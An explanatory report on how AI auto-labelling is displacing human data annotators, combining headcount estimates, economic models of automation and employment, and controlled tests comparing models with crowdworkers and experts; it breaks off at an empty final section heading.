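# Automating data annotation and the livelihoods of human annotators: what past automation and unemployment data show

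## Annotation work, its automation, and the claim that the harm is temporary

Data annotation is the work of adding labels, ratings or corrections to data so that developers can use it to train or test machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People have traditionally prepared these examples by hand. An annotator is anyone paid to do annotation, whatever their contract. AI models can now produce many of the labels, and some annotators are losing tasks and income as a result. People often argue that this harm will be temporary, because cash machines did not eliminate the job of bank teller and generations of machinery have not left most people out of work. That claim needs careful testing, partly because "temporary" can mean that the occupation recovers, that the displaced people recover, or that the economy as a whole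 does.

### Two tasks

An annotator labelling a photograph of a street opens it in a browser, draws a tight rectangle (a "bounding box") around each pedestrian and tags each box. Written guidelines cover the awkward cases, such as a person half hidden behind a van or a reflection in a shop window. A vision model trained on many thousands of these labelled images learns to find pedestrians in new images.

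In the other task, the annotator reads a user's question and two chatbot answers, and picks the better answer. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to make it more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP story published in Dawn, credits labellers with helping self-driving cars recognise pedestrians and chatbots write natural-sounding sentences.

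*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) classes drawing boxes around pedestrians as "labeling" and choosing between two answers as "evaluation". It also includes "production", where the annotator makes something new, such as a video caption. The paper notes that tasks range from fairly objective to extremely subjective. This matters for automation because a box either fits the pedestrian or doesn't, while a preference between two answers is a fact about people, so a model that supplies the preference is predicting what a person would have chosen.

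### Three ways of hiring

**Platform crowdwork** is the loosest arrangement. A client, called the requester, posts tasks online, and crowdworkers take them one at a time as independent contractors. Later platforms followed the model of Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* points out that crowdworkers have to find the tasks themselves and earn nothing while they look. The requester can be hard to identify. For example, Microsoft runs a task platform called UHRS, but workers reach it through vendors such as Clickworker and Appen, which handle registration and payment. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) found that more of its survey respondents had used UHRS than any other platform.

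**Outsourcing firms**, such as Sama in Kenya and Uganda and CloudFactory in Nepal, put annotators in an office under supervisors, usually with hourly pay and a supply of tasks. This is employment, though often insecure. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study for the German development agency, reports agreements of under six months. In Kenya, it found fixed terms that employers deliberately set to end before workers qualified for regular benefits.

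**Expert contracting** is the newest of the three. Companies such as Mercor, founded in 2023, recruit people for their professional knowledge and sell what they write to AI developers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer who had lost that work to ChatGPT. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent holders of advanced degrees among those who take such work.

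The boundaries between the three broad arrangements are blurry. Drawing mainly on *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon and colleagues, 2024), GIZ distinguishes six models, including in-house teams and an Uber pilot that offers data labelling to drivers in 12 Indian cities. But the way people lose work does differ across the three arrangements. An outsourcing firm dismisses someone or lets a contract lapse, which at least leaves a record, whereas a crowdworker finds fewer tasks on the screen.

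### How many people

Nobody has a reliable worldwide count of annotators. The most widely cited figure, 154 to 435 million people, is a World Bank estimate of online gig workers of every kind, from *Working without Borders* (Datta, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The survey behind it asked about any short online task or job that people had found through a website or app in the past year, so the figure includes translators, designers and programmers. The sociologist Casilli (2023) notes in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that the category combines freelancing with micro-tasks. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) nevertheless presents the range as a count of "data laborers". Annotators are probably a small share of the total. An earlier estimate cited in *Working without Borders* gave microwork platforms $0.1 billion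 of a $2 billion online gig market in 2013, although their share of workers would be larger than their share of revenue because the tasks pay so little.

The lower figure, 154 million, is based on registered accounts. Gig workers in the team's surveys were on 1.83 platforms each on average, so adding up the platforms' membership numbers counts many people more than once. People also share accounts, and the surveys implied about 1.19 workers per account, so counting accounts misses some workers. The biggest problem is idle accounts. *How many online workers are there in the world?* (Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany, 2021) estimated that there were 163 million registered profiles, of which about 14 million had ever obtained work. Only 3.3 million, or 2%, had completed ten projects or earned $1,000.

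Datta and colleagues estimate that there are about 52 million active gig workers (60 million in their chapter's conclusion), but they inferred this from website traffic rather than records of paid work. They extrapolated their upper estimate of 435 million from a survey of 7,015 internet users in 17 countries, 956 of them gig workers. When they checked the survey results against estimates from labour-force data for Vietnam and the Philippines, the numbers roughly agreed for people who mainly live off gig work. With occasional workers included, the survey overestimated the number by a factor of more than four.

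The best recent estimate of annotation work covers only the United States. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that nearly 200,000 people earned some money from the industry in 2024, and that it also provided 9,000 full-time jobs. The study adjusts for people who work on several platforms. Scale AI, a large annotation company, paid for the study, and the headcount combines Scale's own data with an estimate of the whole market's revenue.

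The same study puts the US share of world revenue at about a third. If a dollar of revenue elsewhere supports at least as many annotators as a dollar in the US, there were at least 600,000 worldwide in 2024. Pay in Kenya or the Philippines is a fraction of American pay, so a total in the low millions would not be surprising. This extrapolation is crude and should carry little weight, because it assumes that annotators live where the revenue is booked, which is often false.

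Company figures don't settle the matter. Mercor told 凤凰网 that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026), written for the payroll company Deel, counts more than 70,000 "AI trainers" at the end of 2025, presumably only those in Deel's records. Labelbox's *An economic report on the human expertise fueling frontier AI* advertises a network of "millions of domain experts", but that figure counts members and doesn't show how many get paid work. Outsourced staff can be missing from the statistics altogether, because some annotators' contracts call them "customer service representatives", according to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025).

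### How the labour comes out

Auto-labelling means having a model produce the labels. People may then correct them, check a sample or do neither. To see how these variants affect working hours, suppose a requester has 10,000 street images and an annotator needs three minutes for each. Labelling them all by hand would take 500 hours.

The mildest change is pre-labelling. Annotators box an initial batch by hand, the requester trains a model on it, and the model draws boxes on the rest. A person then checks every image, deletes false boxes, adds missing ones and adjusts misplaced edges. If correction takes one minute per image, the job falls to about 167 hours. This saves time only if the model is fairly good, because correcting a bad set of boxes can take longer than starting again. The hours of human work still grow in proportion to the number of images.

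That link breaks once the model's labels stand by default and a person audits only a sample. If an auditor checks $n$ images at random and the true error rate is $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 500 images and a 5% error rate, this is about one percentage point. Checking those 500 images takes 25 hours, whether the batch holds 10,000 images or ten million. A requester may also send people the images on which the model reports low confidence, so the human share of the work becomes smaller and harder. All ten annotators interviewed in China and Australia for *An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) reported getting less work as AI advanced, and said the work that remained was more difficult and slower. This kind of automation would produce that pattern, though ten interviews can't establish how common it is.

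Both methods need a starting batch of human labels for each new task, but a large language model may not. The requester gives it the guidelines that a human annotator would have received ("mark the comment as a complaint if the writer asks for a remedy"), and it labels each item without any training on that task. People still write the guidelines and usually label a small reference set, which Harvey and colleagues call "gold labels", to check the output against. The requester no longer places the bulk order of routine labels that used to come next.

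Preference rating can also be automated. A model reads the question, two answers and a written set of principles for what makes an answer good, then picks one answer. Its picks replace human picks in training the reward model. Human raters have been a regular part of chatbot development. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that workers engaged through several platforms select preferred outputs for its Claude models. When a model does the judging, the people who remain decide on the principles and occasionally check the model's picks against new human ratings, which are the only way to detect that the two have diverged.

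Automation replaces annotators most completely where a program can check the answer. A model attempts a coding problem many times, a test program runs each attempt, and training reinforces whatever led to a pass. No one labels the attempts, although someone had to write the problem and the tests. 凤凰网 attributes the rapid progress of AI in software engineering to this automatic feedback, and the boom in expert contracting to the lack of it in other fields. No objective test can show that a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write criteria to use instead. Writing them is skilled work, but a model can use a finished set of criteria to score any number of attempts, so the expert is paid once for work that replaces many later judgments.

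Automation reduces the labour needed per label, in some cases to almost nothing, but the total labour needed could still rise or fall. Oxford Economics judged in late 2025 that human annotators still made up the dominant share of the market. GIZ argues that even synthetic data, which models generate, needs people to validate and refine it. Cheaper labels could also lead developers to buy far more of them.

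### The reassuring argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case for calm goes roughly like this:

1. Cash machines took over a central task of bank tellers, and the occupation survived.
2. Self-checkout took over a central task of cashiers, and shops still employ cashiers.
3. Labour-saving technology has arrived for generations, and the unemployment rate shows no long-run upward trend.
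4. Therefore the economy will absorb annotators whom models displace, and the harm to them is temporary.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without a further assumption. The first two premises are about the number of jobs in an occupation and the third is about the unemployment rate, but the conclusion is about particular people. A bank could employ as many tellers in 1995 as in 1985 without employing any of the same people. The conclusion requires that when jobs come back, they go to the people who lost them, or that those people find something about as good. People who make the argument rarely state this assumption. Their examples also have a selection problem, since tellers and cashiers are cited because their occupations lasted.

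"Temporary" could mean any of the following:

- **Occupation recovery:** employment in annotation returns to its earlier level or exceeds it.
- **Personal recovery:** the displaced annotators regain their earlier earnings.
- **Aggregate recovery:** the unemployment rate of the whole economy returns to its earlier level.

These can come apart in any direction. Imagine a town with a labour force of 1,000, of whom 50 are unemployed and 100 are annotators earning $20,000 a year. Models take over the labelling, all 100 lose their work, and unemployment jumps from 5% to 15%. Here are three ways the town might look ten years later:

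- The annotation firm employs 110 people, all of them newly qualified lawyers and nurses who grade chatbot answers. Seventy of the original annotators work in warehouses for $13,000, and thirty have stopped looking for work, so the unemployment figures leave them out. Unemployment is 5%. The occupation and the aggregate have recovered, and the people haven't.
- Annotation is gone for good, but a new hospital has hired all 100 former annotators at $22,000. Unemployment is 5%. The people and the aggregate have recovered without the occupation.
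- The models needed more checking than anyone expected, and the firm rehired the original 100 at their old pay. Meanwhile an unrelated car plant closed, and unemployment stands at 9%. Here only the aggregate has failed to recover.

A fall in the national unemployment rate is especially weak evidence that annotators have recovered, because there are so few of them. The American labour force is roughly 170 million people, so if all 200,000 annotators in the Oxford Economics estimate became unemployed, the national rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points. Most annotators who lost work wouldn't be counted as unemployed anyway, because statisticians count anyone who did an hour of paid work in the survey week as employed, including a crowdworker whose hours have fallen from thirty to two. The American rate also doesn't change when an American company stops buying labels from workers in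 Nairobi.

Occupation recovery has a different weakness because it depends on who counts as an annotator. Cunningham's "AI trainers" range from data annotators in the Philippines at $15 an hour to physicians at $100. If the number of physicians multiplies while the workers who draw boxes around objects in images leave, a headcount of all "AI trainers" will show a thriving occupation.

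## Economic theory: when automating part of a job raises or lowers employment in it

Automation reduces the human work in each label (the substitution effect), but it may also increase the number of labels that developers buy (the scale effect). Both effects arise because labour demand is "derived demand". Albrecht's *You are not a horse* gives the example of a restaurant, which hires waiters only because it wants orders taken and mistakes corrected. Likewise, an AI developer wants labelled data, and pays annotators only while they are part of the cheapest way to get it.

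### When cheaper output creates jobs

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, worked out when the scale effect wins. Suppose a textile worker produces $A$ yards of cloth an hour at a wage of $w$. If manufacturers compete and labour is their only cost, the price of a yard settles at $p = w/A$. Employment is the amount of cloth people buy at that price, divided by output per worker: $L = D(p)/A$. Differentiating in logarithms gives

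$$\frac{d \ln L}{d \ln A} = e - 1$$

where $e$ is the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. So a 1% gain in output per worker cuts both the price and the labour per yard by about 1%. If the lower price raises sales by 2%, employment rises by about 1%. If it raises sales by only 0.5%, employment falls by about 0.5%.

Bessen's 2016 article *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job* reports that nineteenth-century machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. Output must therefore have grown roughly fiftyfold or more. In cotton textiles as a whole, labour productivity rose nearly thirtyfold over the century and cloth consumption rose a hundredfold, which implies about three times as much labour if trade is ignored.

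Later, productivity kept rising but employment fell sharply. American mills making broadwoven cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of this decline, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the loss of manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

Bessen attributes the change in demand to saturation. People value some uses of cloth more than others. For example, they would pay a high price for a first set of clothes but not for curtains. While cloth is expensive, people can't afford most of its possible uses, so a price cut leads them to buy much more. Once cloth is cheap, they already have most of the clothes and curtains they want, so a further cut adds little demand.

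The same logic applies to labels. Suppose developers have a million possible uses for a label, with values spread evenly between zero and one dollar, and they buy a label whenever its value exceeds the price. At 80 cents they buy 200,000. A 10% price cut, to 72 cents, raises that to 280,000, a gain of 40%. At 20 cents they buy 800,000, and a 10% cut adds only 20,000, or 2.5%. The developers' preferences are the same in both cases, but at 20 cents they are already buying labels for most of their uses, and the remaining uses are worth little to them.

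Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. He calls these estimates very rough. They also don't independently test the saturation explanation, because he assumed that the values people place on a product follow a lognormal distribution, which always makes demand elastic at high prices and inelastic at low ones. Employment in all three industries rose for decades and then fell while productivity kept growing, which is better evidence for saturation.

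### A worked example for labelling

Bessen's rule treats labour as the only cost, but auto-labelling also requires a model that costs money to run. That cost matters a great deal when automation is nearly complete. Let $s$ be the share of human labour per label that the model removes, $m$ the machine cost per label as a share of the old cost, and $e$ the elasticity of demand. Assume that labour was originally the whole cost of a label, that wages stay fixed and that price equals cost.

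The new price, relative to the old one, is the remaining human labour plus the machine: $(1-s)+m$. Developers respond by buying $((1-s)+m)^{-e}$ times as many labels, each of which takes $1-s$ as much human work as before. Employment relative to its earlier level is therefore

$$\frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}} = (1-s)\,\bigl((1-s)+m\bigr)^{-e}$$

The table shows the results when the machine costs 5% of the old price ($m = 0.05$). Values in every column except the first are multiples of their levels before automation.

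| Human labour removed per label | Price | Labels bought if $e = 1.5$ | Employment if $e = 1.5$ | Employment if $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 2.5 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 17 | 1.72 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 68 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 89 | 0 | 0 |

If demand is inelastic, annotators lose work from the start. If it is elastic, automating 90% of the labour leaves 72% more human work than before, but further automation eliminates that gain. Going from 90% to 99% cuts the human work per label tenfold, while the price falls only from 0.15 to 0.06 because it still includes the cost of the machine. Developers therefore buy only about four times as many labels, and employment falls 60% from its level at 90% automation.

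Employment peaks where $1-s = m/(e-1)$, which is at 90% automation with these numbers, and falls below its original level at about 98%. With a cheaper machine ($m = 0.01$), the peak comes later, and employment is still 3.5 times its original level at 99% automation. So near-complete automation doesn't have to reduce employment, as long as some human work remains and demand stays elastic. But in this example developers would have to buy about 350 times as many labels as before, and saturation makes it doubtful that demand would stay elastic over such a range. With $m = 0.05$ again, suppose that elasticity is 1.5 until the price falls to 0.15 and 0.5 below that. Employment at 99% automation would then be 0.27 times its original level instead of 0.68.

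In the last row, the model does all the work, so extra demand for labels creates no work for annotators, whatever the values of $e$ and $m$.

Job growth under partial automation is therefore poor evidence about near-complete automation. In the elastic market in the table, annotation jobs multiply as auto-labelling spreads, but further progress of the same kind then eliminates them. Bank tellers' jobs survived the arrival of cash machines, which Bessen explains by elastic demand for bank branches, but this precedent has the same limitation.

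Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans discusses this suggestion in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. In the 90% row of the example, it is right if elasticity is 1.5 and badly wrong if elasticity is 0.5. It also depends on people still doing the last 10%.

Automation has usually left some of an occupation's work to humans. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 was largely due to automation. Annotation may be an unusual case, however. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the effect of AI on an occupation depends on how many tasks the job involves as well as on the elasticity of demand. Someone who draws boxes around pedestrians all day has very few tasks,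 and in this respect is closer to an elevator operator than to a bank teller. Bessen also expected automation to remain mostly partial for another ten or twenty years, but that expectation relied on the weaknesses of AI in the late 2010s. Controlled tests can help show how much of the labour current models can remove.

The elasticity for labels is harder to estimate. Labels are an input to AI systems, so developers' demand for them depends on how much more data improves the systems and on what else the money could buy. If labels are a small part of the cost of building a system, making them cheaper won't greatly increase the number of systems built. But a developer might then label whole archives that nobody would have paid people to label. So $e$ could plausibly be above or below one.

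### What the formula leaves out

**Wages.** The formula holds pay fixed. If displaced annotators compete for the remaining tasks, pay will probably fall, which makes human labour cheaper and slows its replacement. Employment would then be higher than the table suggests, but earnings would be lower. Pay can also rise. Gans, drawing on work by economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, explains that the outcome depends on which tasks are automated. If the easy tasks are automated, the job becomes more demanding and fewer people qualify, so wages can rise as employment falls. If the hard tasks are automated, more people can do the remaining work, so employment can rise as wages fall.

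The formula leaves out changes in the quality of labels. When one badly done step can ruin the whole product, automating the routine steps lets people concentrate on the others, which Gans and the economist Avi Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. An annotator who no longer has to draw boxes around clearly visible pedestrians might make fewer mistakes on partly hidden ones, and developers might pay for the improvement. This would help annotators only if human attention still affected the quality of the labels.

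**Competition.** Employment grows in the example because the price falls. If a labelling company with few rivals keeps the savings as profit, developers have no reason to buy more labels, and employment at 90% automation is 0.10 instead of 1.72.

As AI grows, developers may want more labels even if the price stays the same, for example because they have larger budgets or new products. If they would buy twice as many at any given price, every employment figure in the table doubles. The 0.68 becomes 1.36, so employment rises instead of falling, but the figures that were zero stay at zero.

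The formula also omits new kinds of work, which need a different model. The more general reassuring argument about technology and jobs relies heavily on the creation of such work.

### Displacement and reinstatement

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) and *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) model production as a set of tasks, each done by either labour or capital, which here means machines and software. The numerical example that follows simplifies this model.

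In a hypothetical economy that spends equal amounts on 100 tasks, people do 60 of them and receive 60% of national income. If machines take over six of those 60 tasks, labour's share falls to 54% (the **displacement effect**). Because the machines do the six tasks more cheaply, the economy produces more, which raises demand for labour in the tasks that people still do (the **productivity effect**). Output would have to grow by about 11% to restore total pay. If six new tasks then appear that people do better than machines, and six old machine tasks become obsolete, labour's share returns to 60% (the **reinstatement effect**).

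The productivity effect is only as large as the savings, so a machine that saves little can be worse for workers than one that saves a lot. In the labelling formula, with an elasticity of 1.5, a model that removes half the labour per label and costs 5% of the label's old price raises employment to 1.23 times its original level. If the model instead costs 45% of the old price, labels become only 5% cheaper and employment falls to 0.54 times its original level.

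Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) point out in a research brief on their model that new tasks for people won't necessarily arrive as fast as machines take over old ones. In the model, automation makes labour cheaper relative to what it produces, so firms gain more from inventing new uses for it, which pushes the economy back towards balance. How far the balance returns depends on why automation ran ahead. After a chance run of labour-saving inventions, employment and labour's share of income return to their initial levels. If automation has become permanently easier to invent relative to new tasks for people, both settle at a lower level. If capital is cheap enough relative to wages, machines in the model eventually do every task.

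General-purpose AI looks more like a permanent change than a temporary run of luck, since one AI model can do many different labelling tasks with only a change of instructions. But this is a judgement about the technology, which the economic model can't confirm or rule out.

The 2019 paper applies the framework to industry data and attributes the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer the arrival of new tasks from changes in the industry figures instead of observing them, so the size of the reinstatement effect is less certain than it may appear from the arithmetic. But if they are roughly right, the creation of new tasks, which supported employment in earlier periods, had already weakened before large language models arrived.

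### Whether expert annotation is reinstatement for a crowdworker

Expert annotation, which barely existed a decade ago, is the obvious candidate for a new task in this field. As long as experts do it better than machines, it counts as reinstatement for labour in general, but it may not help a crowdworker who used to draw bounding boxes.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on who gets new work, covering the United States from 1940 to 2018. The study found new job titles, such as "Technician, fingernail", added in 2000, by comparing successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of the titles people write on their census forms. It also matched patents to occupations by the similarity of their texts. A patent counted as augmentation if it resembled an occupation's *output*, because it could make that output better or more varied, and as automation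 if it resembled the *tasks* that workers perform.

Most current American employment is in specialties introduced since 1940, which strongly supports the view that economies keep generating work. However, new job titles appeared where augmentation patents were common, and automation patents did not predict them. To better identify cause and effect, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to isolate changes in the flow of patents. They again found that automation reduced employment in the exposed occupations without generating new work in them. An annotator therefore can't count on auto-labelling itself to create replacement tasks in the same line of work.

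Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since 1980, it has been mainly in highly paid professions, and secondarily in low-paid services. In an article published by the World Economic Forum (2020), Acemoglu similarly argues that new tasks have come more slowly since the 1980s and have benefited high-skill workers. Expert annotation fits this pattern closely. A crowdworker with a law degree may be able to move into grading legal answers, but one without a law degree would need years of training for work that might not last that long.

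Computers offer a precedent for an industry gaining jobs that its displaced workers don't get. Bessen found that American occupations with more computer use grew faster, by about 1.7% a year at the sample average, but that occupations tended to shrink when others in the same industry used computers. For example, graphic designers with computers replaced typesetters. Counting both effects, computer use was associated with employment growth of only 0.45% a year, and low-wage occupations tended to lose jobs while high-wage ones gained them. Bessen cautions that the association may not be causal, but it is what one would expect if much of the effect of computers was to move work from one group of people to another.

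Geography makes the mismatch worse. A firm can stop paying a worker in Nairobi to draw bounding boxes and start paying a doctor in Boston for medical grading. Displacement then happens in Kenya and reinstatement in the United States, and higher demand for American doctors raises Kenyan wages very little.

Even within one country, the usual measure of reinstatement, labour's share of income, can fail to show the loss. Suppose developers stop buying 1,000 hours of box-drawing at $5 an hour and start buying 50 hours of legal grading at $100 an hour. They spend $5,000 on labour in both cases, so labour's share of income doesn't change and reinstatement counts as complete. But 95% of the hours have gone, and none of the money reaches the people who drew the boxes.

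In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, less skilled workers can eventually benefit from new tasks. These tasks begin as skilled work, but firms standardise them over time, and people with less training can then do them. Expert annotation could follow a similar path if experienced graders turned their judgement into checklists that any careful reader could apply. But a language model can use a checklist too, so machines might take over the task at about the time it would otherwise have opened up to crowdworkers. This is speculative, but it would close off the main way that less skilled workers share in new tasks in the model.

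That leaves low-paid services, which Autor and colleagues identify as an important source of new work for Americans without college degrees since 1980. They link part of the growth in this work to demographic change, which raised demand for personal services. A former annotator might find a job in these services whatever happens to labelling. But much of the work must be done in person, so the opportunities depend on how much people nearby can afford to spend.

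## Controlled tests: how much labelling models can take over

The effect of auto-labelling on annotators depends partly on how much human labour a model can remove from each label. Researchers have tested this by giving people and models the same items and instructions, then scoring both against reference labels. If the model scores at least as well, a requester could in principle stop buying those labels from people.

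### ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk in 2023

In a much-cited early test, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media platforms moderate content. The tasks were to decide:

- whether a text was relevant to content moderation or, for tweets by members of Congress, to politics
- which of six topics it covered
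- whether it favoured repealing Section 230, a US law central to content moderation
- whether it presented moderation as a problem or a solution
- which of fourteen policy angles it took.

Three trained political science students supplied the reference labels. The researchers gave the same instructions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, used through its programming interface) and to US crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk who had Amazon's "Masters" status and an approval rate above 90%. Without any labelled examples, ChatGPT matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did, averaged across the tasks. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the Mechanical Turk price.

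ChatGPT was also more consistent. Two crowdworkers gave a text the same label about 56% of the time, and two trained coders did so 79% of the time. Two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91% of the time, or 97% on a less random setting. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between people, because a model that misreads sarcasm will probably misread it the same way twice, while two people tend to make different mistakes.

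The accuracy scores have limits too. Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy only on texts where both student coders agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. ChatGPT's accuracy on the yes-or-no relevance question was 83% for tweets by members of Congress but only 59% for a fresh sample of tweets from January 2023. The researchers attributed many of those errors to the lack of examples in the prompt. The Mechanical Turk workers were also easy to outperform, since they agreed with each other only 56% of the time.

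*ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (2023) did not rely on human reference labels, because the task was to name an American politician's party from a tweet, and party affiliation is public record. GPT-4 was more accurate than both the experts and the crowdworkers. Other early results also favoured the models, but less strongly. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), GPT-3.5 beat crowdworkers on one of three yes-or-no text tasks and matched them on the other two.

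The thirtyfold price difference leaves out the cost of checking. At Gilardi and colleagues' prices, a crowdworker's label costs roughly 9 cents. If a requester needs 10,000 labels and also pays trained coders $500 for a reference set, the total is $1,400 with crowdworkers and $530 with the model. For a million labels, the totals are $90,500 and $3,500. Switching to the model saves much more on the larger job, but in both cases the crowdworkers lose all their pay, while the trained coders still receive $500.

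### Newer models

Models have improved a lot since GPT-3.5, and some researchers now use them as the annotators without testing them against a crowd. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset for training safety filters, used two OpenAI models, for example. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o independently judged whether each image was safe and what kind of harm it showed, and the researchers kept the labels on which they agreed. For users' requests and chatbots' responses, the researchers used three specialised models, which often disagreed. They warned that relying on any one of them would introduce bias and error, so they combined all three verdicts into a five-level scale. They responded to unreliable model labels by using more models, which is bad news for annotators who expect model errors to protect their work.

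Even the strongest models disagree on fairly simple labels. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), model judges read a request and a chatbot's answer, then marked whether the answer refused, warned of danger or told the user to be careful. The paper predicted that every pair of judges would agree at least 85% of the time, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on only 77% of items. If each item has one right answer, one of the two models is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 23% and average at least 11.5%.

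People might not do better. The same researchers also collected human labels, and had to discard one file because it exactly repeated another.

For preference labels, it makes sense to compare how well a model and a single person each match a larger group. *TasteBench* (2026) did this for 935 pairs of plant-based foods. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly predicted the panel's ranking of a pair 65.4% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the median untrained panellist. Combining Gemini with a statistical model trained on tasting data raised accuracy to 68.3%, which *TasteBench* equates with about two panellists.

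A requester who pays one untrained taster per comparison could apparently switch to a model without losing accuracy. Averaging many tasters' judgments would probably still be more accurate, and someone had to taste the food to produce the training data. Judging food is also very different from judging chatbot answers, so this is only indirect evidence about the preference ratings that developers use to train chatbots.

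### Contested labels and other languages

An accuracy score assumes that each item has a correct label. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, argues that disagreement between annotators often carries information that this assumption discards. For example, annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and men rating how safe a street feels miss risks that women perceive.

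Suppose seven men rate a street as safe and three women rate it as unsafe. If the requester records the majority vote, a model that answers "safe" is scored as correct even though it misses the women's judgements. Tests scored against majority labels can therefore overstate what models can do on contested questions. But a model's failure to capture disagreement protects annotators only if requesters want to know about it. Requesters who want one label per street can get the same majority label from the model.

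Definitions cause a related problem. Alvarez (2026), of the California Institute of Technology, points out that researchers who give a model a definition of "toxic" or "hateful" assume it will follow that definition. The model could instead apply another sense of the word that it learned in training, and do so very consistently.

The case for human annotators may be stronger in languages and dialects with little written material to train models on. Munir and colleagues warn that automated labelling could erase non-dominant dialects, and describe AI systems failing to decode the slang of the youngest internet users. Gilardi and colleagues left open how well models perform across languages, but noted that crowdworkers' labels may be poor in languages other than English. A model that is weak in Luganda could still replace a crowd that includes few Luganda speakers, so results in English are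 weak evidence of which would do better. Even where people are clearly better, they keep the work only if developers will pay for data in their language.

Having people check a model's labels doesn't fully solve these problems. The review describes a shift from people producing labels to people verifying them, and reports that workers are significantly more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work needed to reject it, a bias called anchoring. This could also lead the requester to pay for too few checks, because the model looks 95% accurate if tired checkers accept 95% of its labels.

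### Expert judgement

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge research proposals in AI safety, a task with no answer key apart from experts' opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

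The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would get 77%. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, which is small enough to support a gap between Fable 5 and the experts but too large to rank the models reliably. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance though they were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents, so skill at practical tasks doesn't seem to imply this kind of judgement.

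Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which would be a systematic mistake rather than just a lack of judgement. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of such a mistake. When both proposals address the same question, models seem to focus too much on how directly each proposal answers it. A mistake that specific may be easy to fix, and the researchers think future models could close the gap.

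The experts' advantage also depended on discussion and on excluding less clear-cut comparisons. Before discussion, their estimated agreement was 53%. After discussion, it was 68% when the analysis included only strongly confident preferences, and 77% when it also excluded close scores. An expert working alone and quickly, as much contract annotation requires, may have little advantage over a model. A reader commenting on the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that both sides had too few resources. The reader estimated that the people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web search.

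Models do much better at a related skill when they can check their ideas. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed series of AI experiments, which a separate coding agent ran and reported on. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The study had only eight tasks, and none of them was annotation. The models could see from each experiment whether an idea had worked, whereas the proposals in TASTE could be compared only with other people's opinions. As with coding, such feedback probably makes human experts easier to replace.

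### Annotators who use models themselves

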